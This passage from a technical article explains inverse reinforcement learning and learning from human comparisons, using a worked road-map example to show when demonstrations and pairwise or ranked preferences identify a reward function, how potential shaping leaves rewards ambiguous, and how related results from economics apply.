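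*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats both likelihoods as special cases of the Plackett-Luce model of rankings. In this model, a person builds a ranking by choosing the best option according to the exponential rule, removing it, and repeating this with the rest. A labeller who ranks all three routes puts the good one first with probability 0.665 and then the direct one above the poor one with probability 0.731, so the whole ranking has probability 0.486. With two options, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A demonstration is a ranking of every possible trajectory in which we see only the first place. When transitions are deterministic, its likelihood is that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

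This allowed Zhu and colleagues to use similar proofs for both problems. For comparisons, with a reward that is linear in d features, they show that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Their bound for demonstrations has the same form, multiplied by the number of trajectories that start from the same state. That number grows very fast. Ten successive two-way forks make 1,024 trajectories. Because the factor is outside the square root, keeping the same guarantee would then take about a million times as many demonstrations. This is a worst-case bound and may be far from the real error. They suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the bound.

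We can try splitting on the road map. If the traveller takes the good route on 67 mornings out of 100, the direct route on 24 and the poor one on 9, we write down "good over direct" and "good over poor" 67 times each, "direct over good" and "direct over poor" 24 times each, and "poor over good" and "poor over direct" 9 times each. Logistic regression on these pairs estimates the gap between good and direct as log(67/24) = 1.03. The maximum-entropy method gives the same estimate, and the true gap is 1. The pairs are not independent, because each morning produces two of them, so the usual error bars would be too narrow.

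OpenAI did something similar with rankings for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked K responses to a prompt, and the training program split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise likelihood and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood both converge on the right weights, but the full likelihood is more precise in large samples. In simulations with rankings of four and of nine options, the full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine.

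When a program turns demonstrations into comparisons, it matters a great deal what the losing options are. Zeng and colleagues describe a method for language models in which the demonstrator's response always counts as preferred and the model's own output as rejected. Their derivation leads to an objective that uses the plain difference in reward between the two. That difference has no upper limit, so in practice they replace it with something like the logistic loss. But fitting the logistic loss to such pairs gives each response a reward of

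log(how often the demonstrator gives it / how often the model gives it),

plus a constant. If the model picks routes on the road map at random, this is the traveller's true reward. If the model already imitates the traveller perfectly, all the routes get the same reward. The data look like comparisons, but nobody judged those pairs, and the fitted numbers depend on how good the model was when it produced the losers. Zeng and colleagues' method alternates between fitting the reward and training the model, so it doesn't rest on a single fit.

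### Is preference learning a special case?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is sometimes the name for the whole enterprise. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), presents RLHF as a form of it. Zeng and colleagues argue for this explicitly. They start with a demonstrator who follows π*, the optimal policy for a language model with a KL penalty, and apply the independence of irrelevant alternatives to a preferred response y and a rejected one y′:

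P(y over y′) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) + π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x, y′)/λ)].

If the reference policy π_ref is uniform, it cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with an inverse temperature of 1/λ. Inverse reinforcement learning models a preference for one action over all the others, while RLHF models a preference between two. When only two actions exist, the two reward-fitting problems are therefore equivalent, and RLHF is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

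The first fork on the road map is such a case. The junction road is worth 3 and the other road is worth 2, if the traveller acts perfectly afterwards. A traveller who chooses on those values with β = 1 takes the junction road with probability 0.731. A labeller who compares the roads by the same values, also with β = 1, prefers the junction road with the same probability, so a record of demonstrations at that fork is also a record of comparisons.

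In a rival description, both methods are special cases of choice modelling. Zeng and colleagues supply much of this description themselves. They take the likelihood for comparisons from random-utility models, in which a person picks the option whose reward plus a random disturbance is highest. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the result is Bradley-Terry. They take the likelihood for demonstrations from perturbed-utility models, in which a person maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the result is the formula for π*.

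Both inferences take forms that economists would recognise. Rawat and Rust describe inverse reinforcement learning as a dynamic version of random utility, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the preference loss as maximum likelihood for a choice model whose alternatives are trajectory segments.

No experiment could decide between these descriptions, because they lead to the same formulas. The special-case claim is correct under the conditions that Zeng and colleagues state, but it is weaker than it sounds. To turn a labeller's answer into an inverse reinforcement learning problem, we have to treat the labeller as an agent making one decision between two actions, "pick the first" and "pick the second", and any choice fits that description. A problem with a single step also leaves out the planning that makes inverse reinforcement learning hard. We could equally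 call inverse reinforcement learning a special case of learning from rankings, if we treat a demonstration as a ranking with everything but the first place missing.

Choice modelling seems the more useful description because the researcher must specify the available options, the value of each and the source of the randomness, which is where the two kinds of data differ. Bıyık also studies questions in which a person picks the best of several trajectories. These fall between a comparison and a demonstration, and it would be odd to have to classify them as one or the other.

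### Conditions for the match

For the restricted record of a demonstrator to match the answers of a labeller, the following have to hold:

- Both people have the same reward function and the same inverse temperature.
- The researcher knows the demonstrator's menu, and no default favours some options over others.
- Both people evaluate the same kind of option, either whole trajectories or single actions with the same values.
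- Discounting does not change how the demonstrator weighs a later choice once they reach it.
- Actions have certain outcomes, or both people evaluate the chances in the same way.

**The same reward and inverse temperature.** Suppose a person drives with inverse temperature β = 1 but answers questions with β = 3. They choose the good route over the direct one 73% of the time when driving and 95% of the time when answering. A program that assumes β = 1 for both infers a reward gap between the routes of 1 from the driving and 3 from the answers. Both estimates rank the routes in the same order, so the error may do no harm until someone combines the two data sets.

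There is also reason to expect such differences. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people don't make mistakes. Their choices look random because they know something the observer doesn't, such as that the good road has a queue today. A labeller comparing two clips has no use for such private knowledge, so their inconsistency is more likely to come from inattention or a close call. The Gumbel formula can describe both kinds of noise, but the amounts need not be equal. The "same reward" condition is even harder to meet when the data come from many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that pooled comparisons estimate a single score that depends partly on how the researchers sampled and combined the answers.

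**A known menu and no default.** Suppose the traveller has a habit of taking the direct road, so that with equal rewards they would take it twice as often as the good route. With the true rewards, this habit lowers the odds of choosing the good route over the direct road from 2.7 to 1.4. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these choices gives a reward gap of 0.31 instead of 1, because the program counts the habit as part of the reward. Fitting it to the choices of a labeller with no such habit still gives a gap of 1. Language models also have strong habits. If a reference policy makes one response ten times as likely as another and the program ignores this, the inferred difference in reward shifts by λ log 10.

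Even a traveller without habits can cause the same error. Suppose someone paints a line down the good road and the researcher lists the two lanes as separate routes. The model's predicted chance that the traveller takes the good road rises from 67% to 80%, although the road is no better. If the traveller goes on as before, the program fits the unchanged record by lowering its estimate of the good road's value, and the inferred gap is again 0.31. Listing an option twice has the same mathematical effect as doubling its default weight. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after a commuter whose choices should not change when half the buses are repainted.

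A "uniform" reference policy is therefore uniform over whichever list of options someone chose. This matters for text, where one answer can have a handful of possible wordings and another thousands. The problem doesn't arise for the labeller, who chooses between exactly the two responses shown.

A labeller can also be asked to compare options that no demonstrator chooses between. On the road map, a researcher can show the last stretch of the good route next to the whole direct route, although a traveller can't choose between these two from any point on the map. Restricting a demonstrator's record can't produce that comparison, so the derivation doesn't cover it.

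**The same kind of option.** Zhu and colleagues set out both kinds of learning twice, once for people who choose whole trajectories by their return and once for people who choose single actions by their value under the best policy. With β = 1, the road map gives:

| What the person evaluates | Labeller | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Whole routes, by return | Good over direct: 0.731 | Takes the good route: 0.665 |
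| One road at a time, by optimal value | Junction road over direct road: 0.731 | Takes the junction road (0.731), then the good road (0.881): 0.644 |

Each row is consistent with itself, but mixing them causes errors. If the traveller chooses road by road, they take the good route 64.4% of the time and the direct route 26.9% of the time. The good route's share of those two is 0.705, below the 0.731 that a labeller comparing whole routes would give, so the inferred gap is 0.87. The shortfall comes from label bias, which favours routes with fewer forks.

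The soft values of maximum causal entropy fix this for the demonstrator, whose probability of taking the good route returns to 0.665. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a matching result for comparisons of actions. If a labeller's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with soft optimal values, the policy that minimises the preference loss is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Maximum causal entropy assumes the demonstrator follows this same policy. On the road map, this labeller prefers the junction road to the direct road with probability 0.755, which is also the probability that the demonstrator takes it (0.665 + 0.090).

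The match depends on the labeller valuing actions in an unusual way. The junction has a soft value of 3.13, though no road out of it is worth more than 3. The extra 0.13 comes from having two ways to continue. If ten roads led out of the junction and each were worth 3, its soft value would be 5.3. A labeller who considers only the best a traveller could do from there would answer 3 in both cases.

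So far the discount factor γ has been 1. With γ = 0.5, the good route is worth 1.5 from the start and the poor one 0.5, so a traveller who picks a whole route before setting out favours the good one by 2.7 to 1. A traveller who decides at the junction compares undiscounted rewards of 3 and 1, and favours the good road by 7.4 to 1. The timing of the choice matters because the same noise applies to a gap of 1 at the start and 2 at the junction, and soft values don't remove this difference. A labeller's answers could match either traveller, depending on whether the clips begin at the start or at the junction and whether the researcher discounts within them.

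### When outcomes depend on chance

The last condition needs more explanation because "which road is better?" can mean several things. In the earlier example, one road has a return of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always has a return of 2. The original maximum-entropy rule weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its return, so it gives a 0.79 probability of choosing the gamble. The causal-entropy rule averages the returns before taking the exponential, so it gives 0.5.

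Reward-rational choice agrees with the causal-entropy rule here, because its formula also puts the average inside the exponential. Jeon and colleagues found the same distinction when they recast an earlier method, which infers people's preferences from the state of a room, as reward-rational choice. For example, if a carpet lies across a shortcut and nobody has walked on it, people probably want to keep it clean. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have left the room in this state, while the reward-rational version averages their returns before taking the exponential. Jeon and colleagues say the two versions would agree only if a linear rule replaced the exponential one.

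Using the wrong rule distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the traveller splits evenly between the gamble and the sure road, and a researcher who knows the gamble's payoffs uses the original rule to infer the sure road's reward. The rule gives the gamble a weight of 0.5 × exp(4) + 0.5 × exp(0) = 27.8. An even split requires the sure road to have the same weight, so the researcher infers a reward of log 27.8 = 3.3, when the true reward is 2.

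A labeller who watches clips answers a different question. A clip shows one outcome of the gamble, either the 4 or the 0. With β = 1, the labeller prefers the lucky clip to the sure road with probability 0.88 and the unlucky clip with probability 0.12. Over many clips this averages 0.5, the same as the causal-entropy prediction, but only because 4 and 0 lie equally far from 2. Take a gamble that pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, which also has an expected return of 2:

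| Rule | 4 or 0 at even odds | 10 one time in five, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability times exponentiated return | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| Causal entropy (expected return) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labeller shown what happened | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.30 doesn't mean that the labeller dislikes risk, because the gamble yields nothing in four out of five clips, and in those the sure road turns out better.

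The clips work well for estimating the reward itself, as long as the labeller judges what happened. They put the lucky outcome 2 above the sure road and the unlucky one 2 below it, and the program doesn't need the odds. A labeller who judges the decision instead would say that taking a fair gamble was as good as taking the sure 2, however it came out. Because the program treats the answers as judgments of outcomes, it would then estimate that 4, 2 and 0 are all worth the same. The researcher could avoid this by describing the gamble to the labeller instead of showing one result. The reward-rational rule then gives each option a probability of 0.5, and the labeller and the demonstrator are again answering the same question.

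Text generation meets more of these conditions than driving does. Its transitions are deterministic, except in a conversation with several turns, where the model does not choose what the user writes next. A single reward usually covers the whole response, so discounting has no effect. The remaining issues are the reference policy, the many ways to word a single answer, and whether the people who write demonstrations want the same things as the people who compare responses.

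## Which reward functions can observed behaviour not tell apart?

Even with the right human model and an unlimited record of behaviour, an observer will find that many reward functions fit. The extreme case, which Ng and Russell noted in 2000, is a reward of zero for every step. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a perfect demonstrator might do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another degenerate example, which rewards whichever action the demonstrator takes in each state and gives zero for the rest. It fits the record only by assuming that the demonstrator likes doing whatever they do. For a traveller who always takes the good route, it could assign 1 to the junction and good roads and 0 to the direct and poor ones.

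### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards fit each common kind of data. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited amounts. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the division of all rewards into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. The data can identify only the group that contains the true reward. A program that outputs a single reward uses some other criterion to select it from the group, such as the penalty on large rewards in Ng and Russell's method.

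We can describe a group of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour by listing the changes that turn one into another. If behaviour determines the reward "up to" a certain kind of change, changes of that kind don't affect the behaviour, and any other change would.

Noisy behaviour can tell apart more reward functions than perfect behaviour can. From a noisy traveller's choice probabilities, we can work out what a perfect traveller would do, which is to take the most probable road at each fork. But we can't recover the probabilities from the perfect traveller's choices. Two rewards that produce the same noisy behaviour therefore always produce the same perfect behaviour, but the reverse is not always true.

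### Perfect demonstrators

A perfect demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. These are all the changes that keep the same set of best actions in every state. To construct one, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with zero for states where behaviour ends. Then choose rewards so that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) for every best action a,

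and so that the left-hand side is smaller than Ψ(s) for every other action. The numbers Ψ(s) become the values of the states under the new reward.

If we choose values of 10 for the start and 4 for the junction on the road map, the reward must be 4 for the good road and 6 for the junction road. The poor road can have any reward below 4, and the direct road any reward below 10. A traveller whose rewards are 6 for the junction road, 4 for the good road, 3.9 for the poor road and −1,000 for the direct road behaves exactly like one with the true rewards of 0, 3, 1 and 2.

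This result assumes that a demonstrator who has several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. An action the demonstrator never takes must then be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward, because a traveller with that reward would use every road. Real people may not do this. Someone with two equally good roads to work might take the same one every day out of habit, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the other was worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error if the aim is to compute a good policy, since it can't make a bad action look optimal.

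A record of trajectories can contain even less information than the full policy. Suppose the direct road gave a reward of 4. A perfect traveller would always take it and never reach the junction, so the record would not show what they would do there. The rewards beyond the junction could be almost anything, as long as every route through it was worth less than 4.

### Why mistakes are informative

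A perfect traveller at the junction takes the good road every time, whether it is better by 2 or by 0.01. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with β = 1 takes it 88% of the time in the first case and just over 50% in the second. The frequency of mistakes therefore measures how much they cost. Since the best action has an advantage of 0, the observer can recover the advantage of every other action from the choice probabilities:

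A(s, a) = (1/β) · log(π(a|s) / π(best action|s)).

At the junction this gives log(0.119/0.881) = −2 for the poor road. At the start, a traveller who expects to act perfectly afterwards takes the direct road 27% of the time, which gives it a value of −1. The noise also rules out the zero reward, because under that reward the traveller would take each road equally often at every fork.

The observer must know β to use the formula. Otherwise, doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities, so behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward. The observer also needs more data for careful people than for careless ones. With β = 10, the traveller takes the poor road by mistake about once in 500 million visits to the junction. An observer with a realistic amount of data would see no mistakes and learn only that the good road is better.

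Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. Maximum causal entropy behaviour leaves the same ambiguity. In both cases the agent eventually tries every available action, so observing trajectories instead of the full policy leaves only one more part of the reward undetermined, the reward for transitions that cannot be reached from the start.

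### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The person gains the potential of the state they enter and loses the potential of the state they leave. States where behaviour ends have a potential of zero. Suppose the junction has a potential of 5, the start has 0, and γ = 1:

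| Road | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| Good | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Poor | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The good route now returns 5 − 2 = 3, the poor route 5 − 4 = 1 and the direct route 2, as before. At the junction, the good road still beats the poor one by 2. The traveller therefore behaves the same at every fork, however noisy or careful their choices are. Under the original rewards, the traveller doesn't care about reaching the junction and enjoys both roads out of it, but under the new ones they love reaching it and dislike both roads out. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a simpler example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

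On any map, the return of a segment that runs from state s₀ to state sₙ in n steps changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over a complete trajectory, the first term is zero or shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every trajectory that starts in s₀, so it can't affect which one the person prefers. For the same reason, V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same.

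Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping if behaviour never ends. Giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ) adds c to the reward at every step. This doesn't work on the road map, where the exits must keep a potential of zero. The good route has two steps and the direct route has one, so adding 1 to the reward for every road would raise the good route's total by 2 and the direct route's by only 1, and the traveller would take the good route more often.

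In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment. Cao and colleagues proved a converse for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy rule. They let the reward depend on the state and action, with λ = 1/β. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any numbers v(s) whatsoever, there is exactly one reward that produces both π as the behaviour and v as the soft values:

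R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Each choice of v gives a different reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n numbers remain free. The road map has four rewards and two forks, so the behaviour fixes the log-odds at each fork and leaves the potentials of the start and the junction free.

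The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward the logarithm of the choice probability. With this reward, inverse reinforcement learning reduces to behaviour cloning, as described earlier. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly but equals the true reward only if the true soft value of every state is zero.

### Redistribution over successor states

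The second kind of change, redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. It matters only when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a traveller who chooses by expected return treats a road that gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal odds the same as one that gives 10 or −6 with equal odds, because both average 2. The traveller commits to the road before learning the outcome, so an observer can't infer from their choices how the reward is split between outcomes.

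Researchers often avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which leaves nothing to redistribute between outcomes. This is safe if the person doesn't care about the outcome beyond its effect on later rewards, but behaviour can't confirm that. The assumption also still allows much potential shaping. On the road map, each road leads to one known place, so any potential can still be used to shape the reward.

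### Adding environments and discount rates

Behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal shaping because the reward for reaching a state always comes with the reward for what follows. Changing where actions lead can separate the two. Suppose roadworks on the junction road divert half of all travellers straight to an exit. The diverted travellers still collect the junction road's own reward, but they never choose between the good road and the poor one. The table shows how a traveller with β = 1 who follows the maximum causal entropy rule behaves under three rewards that fit the usual behaviour equally well.

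| Reward | Junction | Direct | Good | Poor | Takes the junction road, usually | With roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 76% | 39% |
| Potential of 5 at the junction | 5 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 76% | 89% |
| Logarithm of the choice probabilities | −0.28 | −1.41 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 76% | 76% |

An observer who sees the traveller in both environments can rule out the second and third rewards and solve for most of the true one. The log-odds of taking the junction road rather than the direct road are 1.13 in normal conditions and −0.44 with roadworks. The only difference between the environments is that roadworks halve the traveller's chance of reaching the junction, so the junction's soft value is twice the 1.56 gap between the log-odds, or 3.13. Adding the log probability of each choice at the junction to this value gives a reward of 3 for the good road and 1 for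 the poor one.

An observer could learn as much from a second traveller with the same rewards but a different discount rate as from the roadworks. If this traveller discounts at γ = 0.5, they also take the junction road 39% of the time, because halving the weight of the future has the same effect on this choice as halving the chance of getting there. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees behaviour for the same reward under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, provided the environments meet a technical condition. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a potential in the first environment and a potential in the second can change the true reward into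 the same new reward.

The road map does not meet the condition. Adding 10 to the reward for both roads out of the start does not change any choice in either environment, because no road leads back to the start. The observer learns that the reward for the direct road is 2 higher than the reward for the junction road, but not what either reward is.

Checking the condition directly means considering every possible pair of potentials. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a test that a computer can run. Write the unknown reward twice using Cao and colleagues' formula, once for each demonstrator, and set the two expressions equal:

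λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′).

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that the equations determine every combination of the unknowns except one. That combination corresponds to adding a constant to the reward, which behaviour cannot reveal in a task that never ends. With three demonstrators, the required rank is 3n − 1.

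If both demonstrators act in the same environment and differ only in their discount rates, the test is simpler. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the expected next value of every non-constant quantity depends on the action taken. This means the demonstrators' actions have to influence every feature of what happens next.

Many real tasks have features that nobody's actions influence, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues show that if one of these variables evolves independently of everything else, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, if two drivers differ only in whether they like sunshine, they will take the same roads in every city and at every discount rate, because neither can change the weather.

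Small estimation errors can also undermine a positive result in practice. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The road map is similarly sensitive to errors in the choice probabilities. If the roadworks diverted only 1% of travellers instead of half, the two environments would still be enough in principle, but the log-odds would differ by only 0.03. An error of 0.01 in measuring that difference would change the estimated value of the junction by 1.

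Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), let the learner choose the environments in which it observes behaviour. They separate two kinds of unidentifiability. The first is representational, where different rewards would lead to the same behaviour in any environment, and they argue that it is superficial. The second is experimental, where the rewards would lead to different behaviour, but only in environments the observer hasn't seen. Their algorithm removes the experimental kind after observing on the order of log(d/ε) environments, where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the error allowed. Because the growth is logarithmic, dividing the allowed error by a thousand adds only a fixed number of environments.

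That guarantee requires wide freedom to redesign the world. Amin and Singh also consider a more realistic case with a limited range of environments and only a few demonstrations. Here, their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that should eliminate the largest share of the remaining reward functions. In a simple maze, this did much better than methods that observe a single environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that if there is only one environment, the ambiguity remains even when the human actively helps, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

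### Deadlines, features and sparsity

Behaviour in one environment is sometimes enough to tell reward functions apart. If a task has a fixed deadline and the reward function stays the same throughout, the record includes choices made with many steps left and with only one. On the last step there is no future to consider, so differences in the choice probabilities directly measure differences in immediate reward. Earlier choices then show how the future affects behaviour. Observing choices at different distances from the deadline therefore gives some of the information that a second environment would.

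Kim and colleagues (2021) found conditions on the graph of states for this to succeed. As Rawat and Rust summarise them, the graph must be coverable, which means roughly that paths through it can take in all the states, and aperiodic, which means that the states don't fall into groups that the person visits in a fixed rotation. For example, a traveller who alternates between towns and campsites on ten-night trips always spends five nights in towns. Adding 1 to the reward for every town raises the total reward of every possible trip by 5. This doesn't change how the trips compare, so the traveller's choices can't show whether towns are worth the extra 1. If a single road joined two towns, some trips would include more towns than others and the ambiguity would disappear.

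Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that doesn't depend on the action can be identified from one demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues note that the environment must have the same property as when identifying a reward from two demonstrators with different discount rates. They also show that a reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of known features, because there are fewer unknowns. If no weighted sum of the features equals a constant, a suitable pair of environments can determine the reward exactly, including the constant that is usually left undetermined.

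Shehab and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the person's reward can change from one step to the next. The observer can then choose a separate set of values v for every step, so a task with n states and T steps leaves nT free numbers instead of n. They consider two ways to pick a reward from this larger set. The first chooses the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

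Their second method looks for the reward that needs the fewest features when no features are given in advance. This is a harder optimisation problem, which they approximate with a convex one. In several small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

Unlike adding an environment, these methods take their extra information from the researcher rather than the person. If someone's preferences really do change every day, the reward with the fewest changes may still explain all of their behaviour, and the researcher won't be able to detect the mistake from the record. Observing the person in a second environment can show that the researcher's guess is wrong, as it did with the roadworks.

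### The same problem in economics

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models reached the same result separately. Rawat and Rust trace it to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Because the choice probabilities in these models have the same exponential form, taking the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities gives

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)),

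so behaviour identifies only differences between the values of actions in the same state. The rewards that fit are the true one plus every possible potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

Economists also treat the person's discount rate and their beliefs about where each action leads as unknown. To deal with beliefs, they usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and estimate those probabilities from data. Many studies assume a discount rate, though Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that behaviour can identify it under rational expectations if the rewards meet certain restrictions.

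To recover the reward itself, economists either assume a formula with few parameters or use an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they claim to know. Knowing one reward per state fixes n numbers, exactly as many as observed behaviour leaves undetermined. In the study of serialised fiction, the anchor action was closing the app, with a reward of zero.

Suppose an economist studying the road map wrongly anchors the rewards for the direct road and the poor road at zero, when they are really 2 and 1. The observed behaviour then implies rewards of 2 for the good road and −1 for the junction road. These rewards reproduce the usual choices perfectly, so no test of fit can detect the error. With the roadworks, however, the economist would predict that 52% of travellers take the junction road, when the true figure is 39%.

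Researchers can sometimes safely assume the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, whose reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the researchers could use the players' choices of where to serve to infer their beliefs about their chances of winning.

Another response is to work out which predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about new policies have this property even when the reward is only partially identifiable. One example on the road map is the share of travellers who would still head for the junction if the good road were closed. The predicted share is 27% under the true reward, the reward with a potential of 5, the logarithm of the choice probabilities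 and the wrongly anchored reward, so an economist who needed only that number would not have to choose between them.

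## Do comparisons leave less ambiguity than behaviour?

A demonstrator always takes a step together with whatever follows it, which is why behaviour in one environment can't rule out potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a fact about the model that no amount of data can change. A labeller, however, can judge a step separately from what follows. Suppose we ask a labeller with β = 1 to compare a clip of the junction road that stops at the junction with a clip of the direct road. The table gives the predicted answers to this and two other questions, under three rewards that fit the traveller's usual behaviour equally well.

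| Chance that the labeller prefers | True reward | Potential of 5 at the junction | Logarithm of the choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good route to direct route | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Good road to poor road | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Junction road to direct road | 12% | 95% | 76% |

The question about the junction road can separate these rewards quickly, whereas questions about whole routes or about the two roads out of the junction can't. A single answer favouring the direct road is nearly 19 times as likely under the true reward as under the one with a potential of 5. These predictions assume that the labeller counts only the reward inside each clip and ignores where the junction leads.

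### Noisy comparisons of segments and trajectories

Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in every environment. If a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, and we know the answer probabilities for all pairs of segments, we can work out the reward for every step that can occur. Their segments can have any length, including zero, which makes the proof short. An empty segment has a return of 0, so comparing a single step with an empty segment gives

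R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the step to nothing. A labeller with β = 1 prefers the direct road to nothing 88% of the time, so its reward is log(0.881/0.119) = 2.

Comparing clips rules out redistribution over successor states as well as potential shaping, because the labeller sees which outcome occurred. The labeller prefers a clip with a reward of 10 to the direct road much more reliably than a clip with a reward of 4.

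Most of this advantage disappears if the labeller sees only complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that the answers then leave potential shaping undetermined, as long as every starting state has the same potential. Such shaping changes the return of every trajectory by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. On the road map, comparisons of complete routes determine how much better the good route is than the direct one, and how much better the direct one is than the poor one. These are two numbers for four unknown rewards, the same as we get from behaviour. Having the labeller state the exact return of each complete trajectory would hardly help, because it would only fix the potential of the starting states at zero.

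Comparisons of complete trajectories can still reveal more than behaviour if people start from different places. Suppose some travellers start from a village instead of the usual town. Adding 10 to the reward for every road out of the village doesn't change their behaviour, because none of the recorded travellers chose where to start. But the extra 10 would affect a labeller's comparison between a trip from the village and a trip from the town.

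Chance can also help comparisons identify rewards. With the roadworks from the previous section, some trips end right after the junction road. Comparing one of these with a trip that continued along the good road gives the good road's reward of 3, because both travellers collected the same reward on the junction road. We can't work out this number from travellers' behaviour during the roadworks unless we also know how they behave in normal conditions.

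### Why inconsistent answers reveal the size of a gap

Noisy comparisons of segments leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones, because a labeller's mistakes are informative for the same reason as a demonstrator's. For a Bradley-Terry labeller, the log-odds of preferring one segment to another equal β times the difference in their returns. Noisy answers therefore give cardinal information (how much better one segment is), while perfect answers give only ordinal information (which segment is better).

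How much ambiguity comparisons leave depends heavily on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose a labeller presses the wrong key on one pair in ten, regardless of how much the two clips differ in return. The labeller then picks the better clip 90% of the time in every pair with unequal returns, so the answers show only how the clips rank by return, not how far apart their returns are.

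Smaller departures from the formula also distort the result. Christiano and colleagues' model allowed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. If a labeller does this but the program uses the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the better clip wins at most 95% of the time, so the inferred gap is at most log 19, or about 2.9. True gaps of 5 and 10 come out as 2.8 and 2.9. Noise that follows a bell curve, as in Thurstone's model, makes large gaps come out too large instead. If we scale it to match the Bradley-Terry model at a gap of 1, a true gap of 5 comes out as 6.9.

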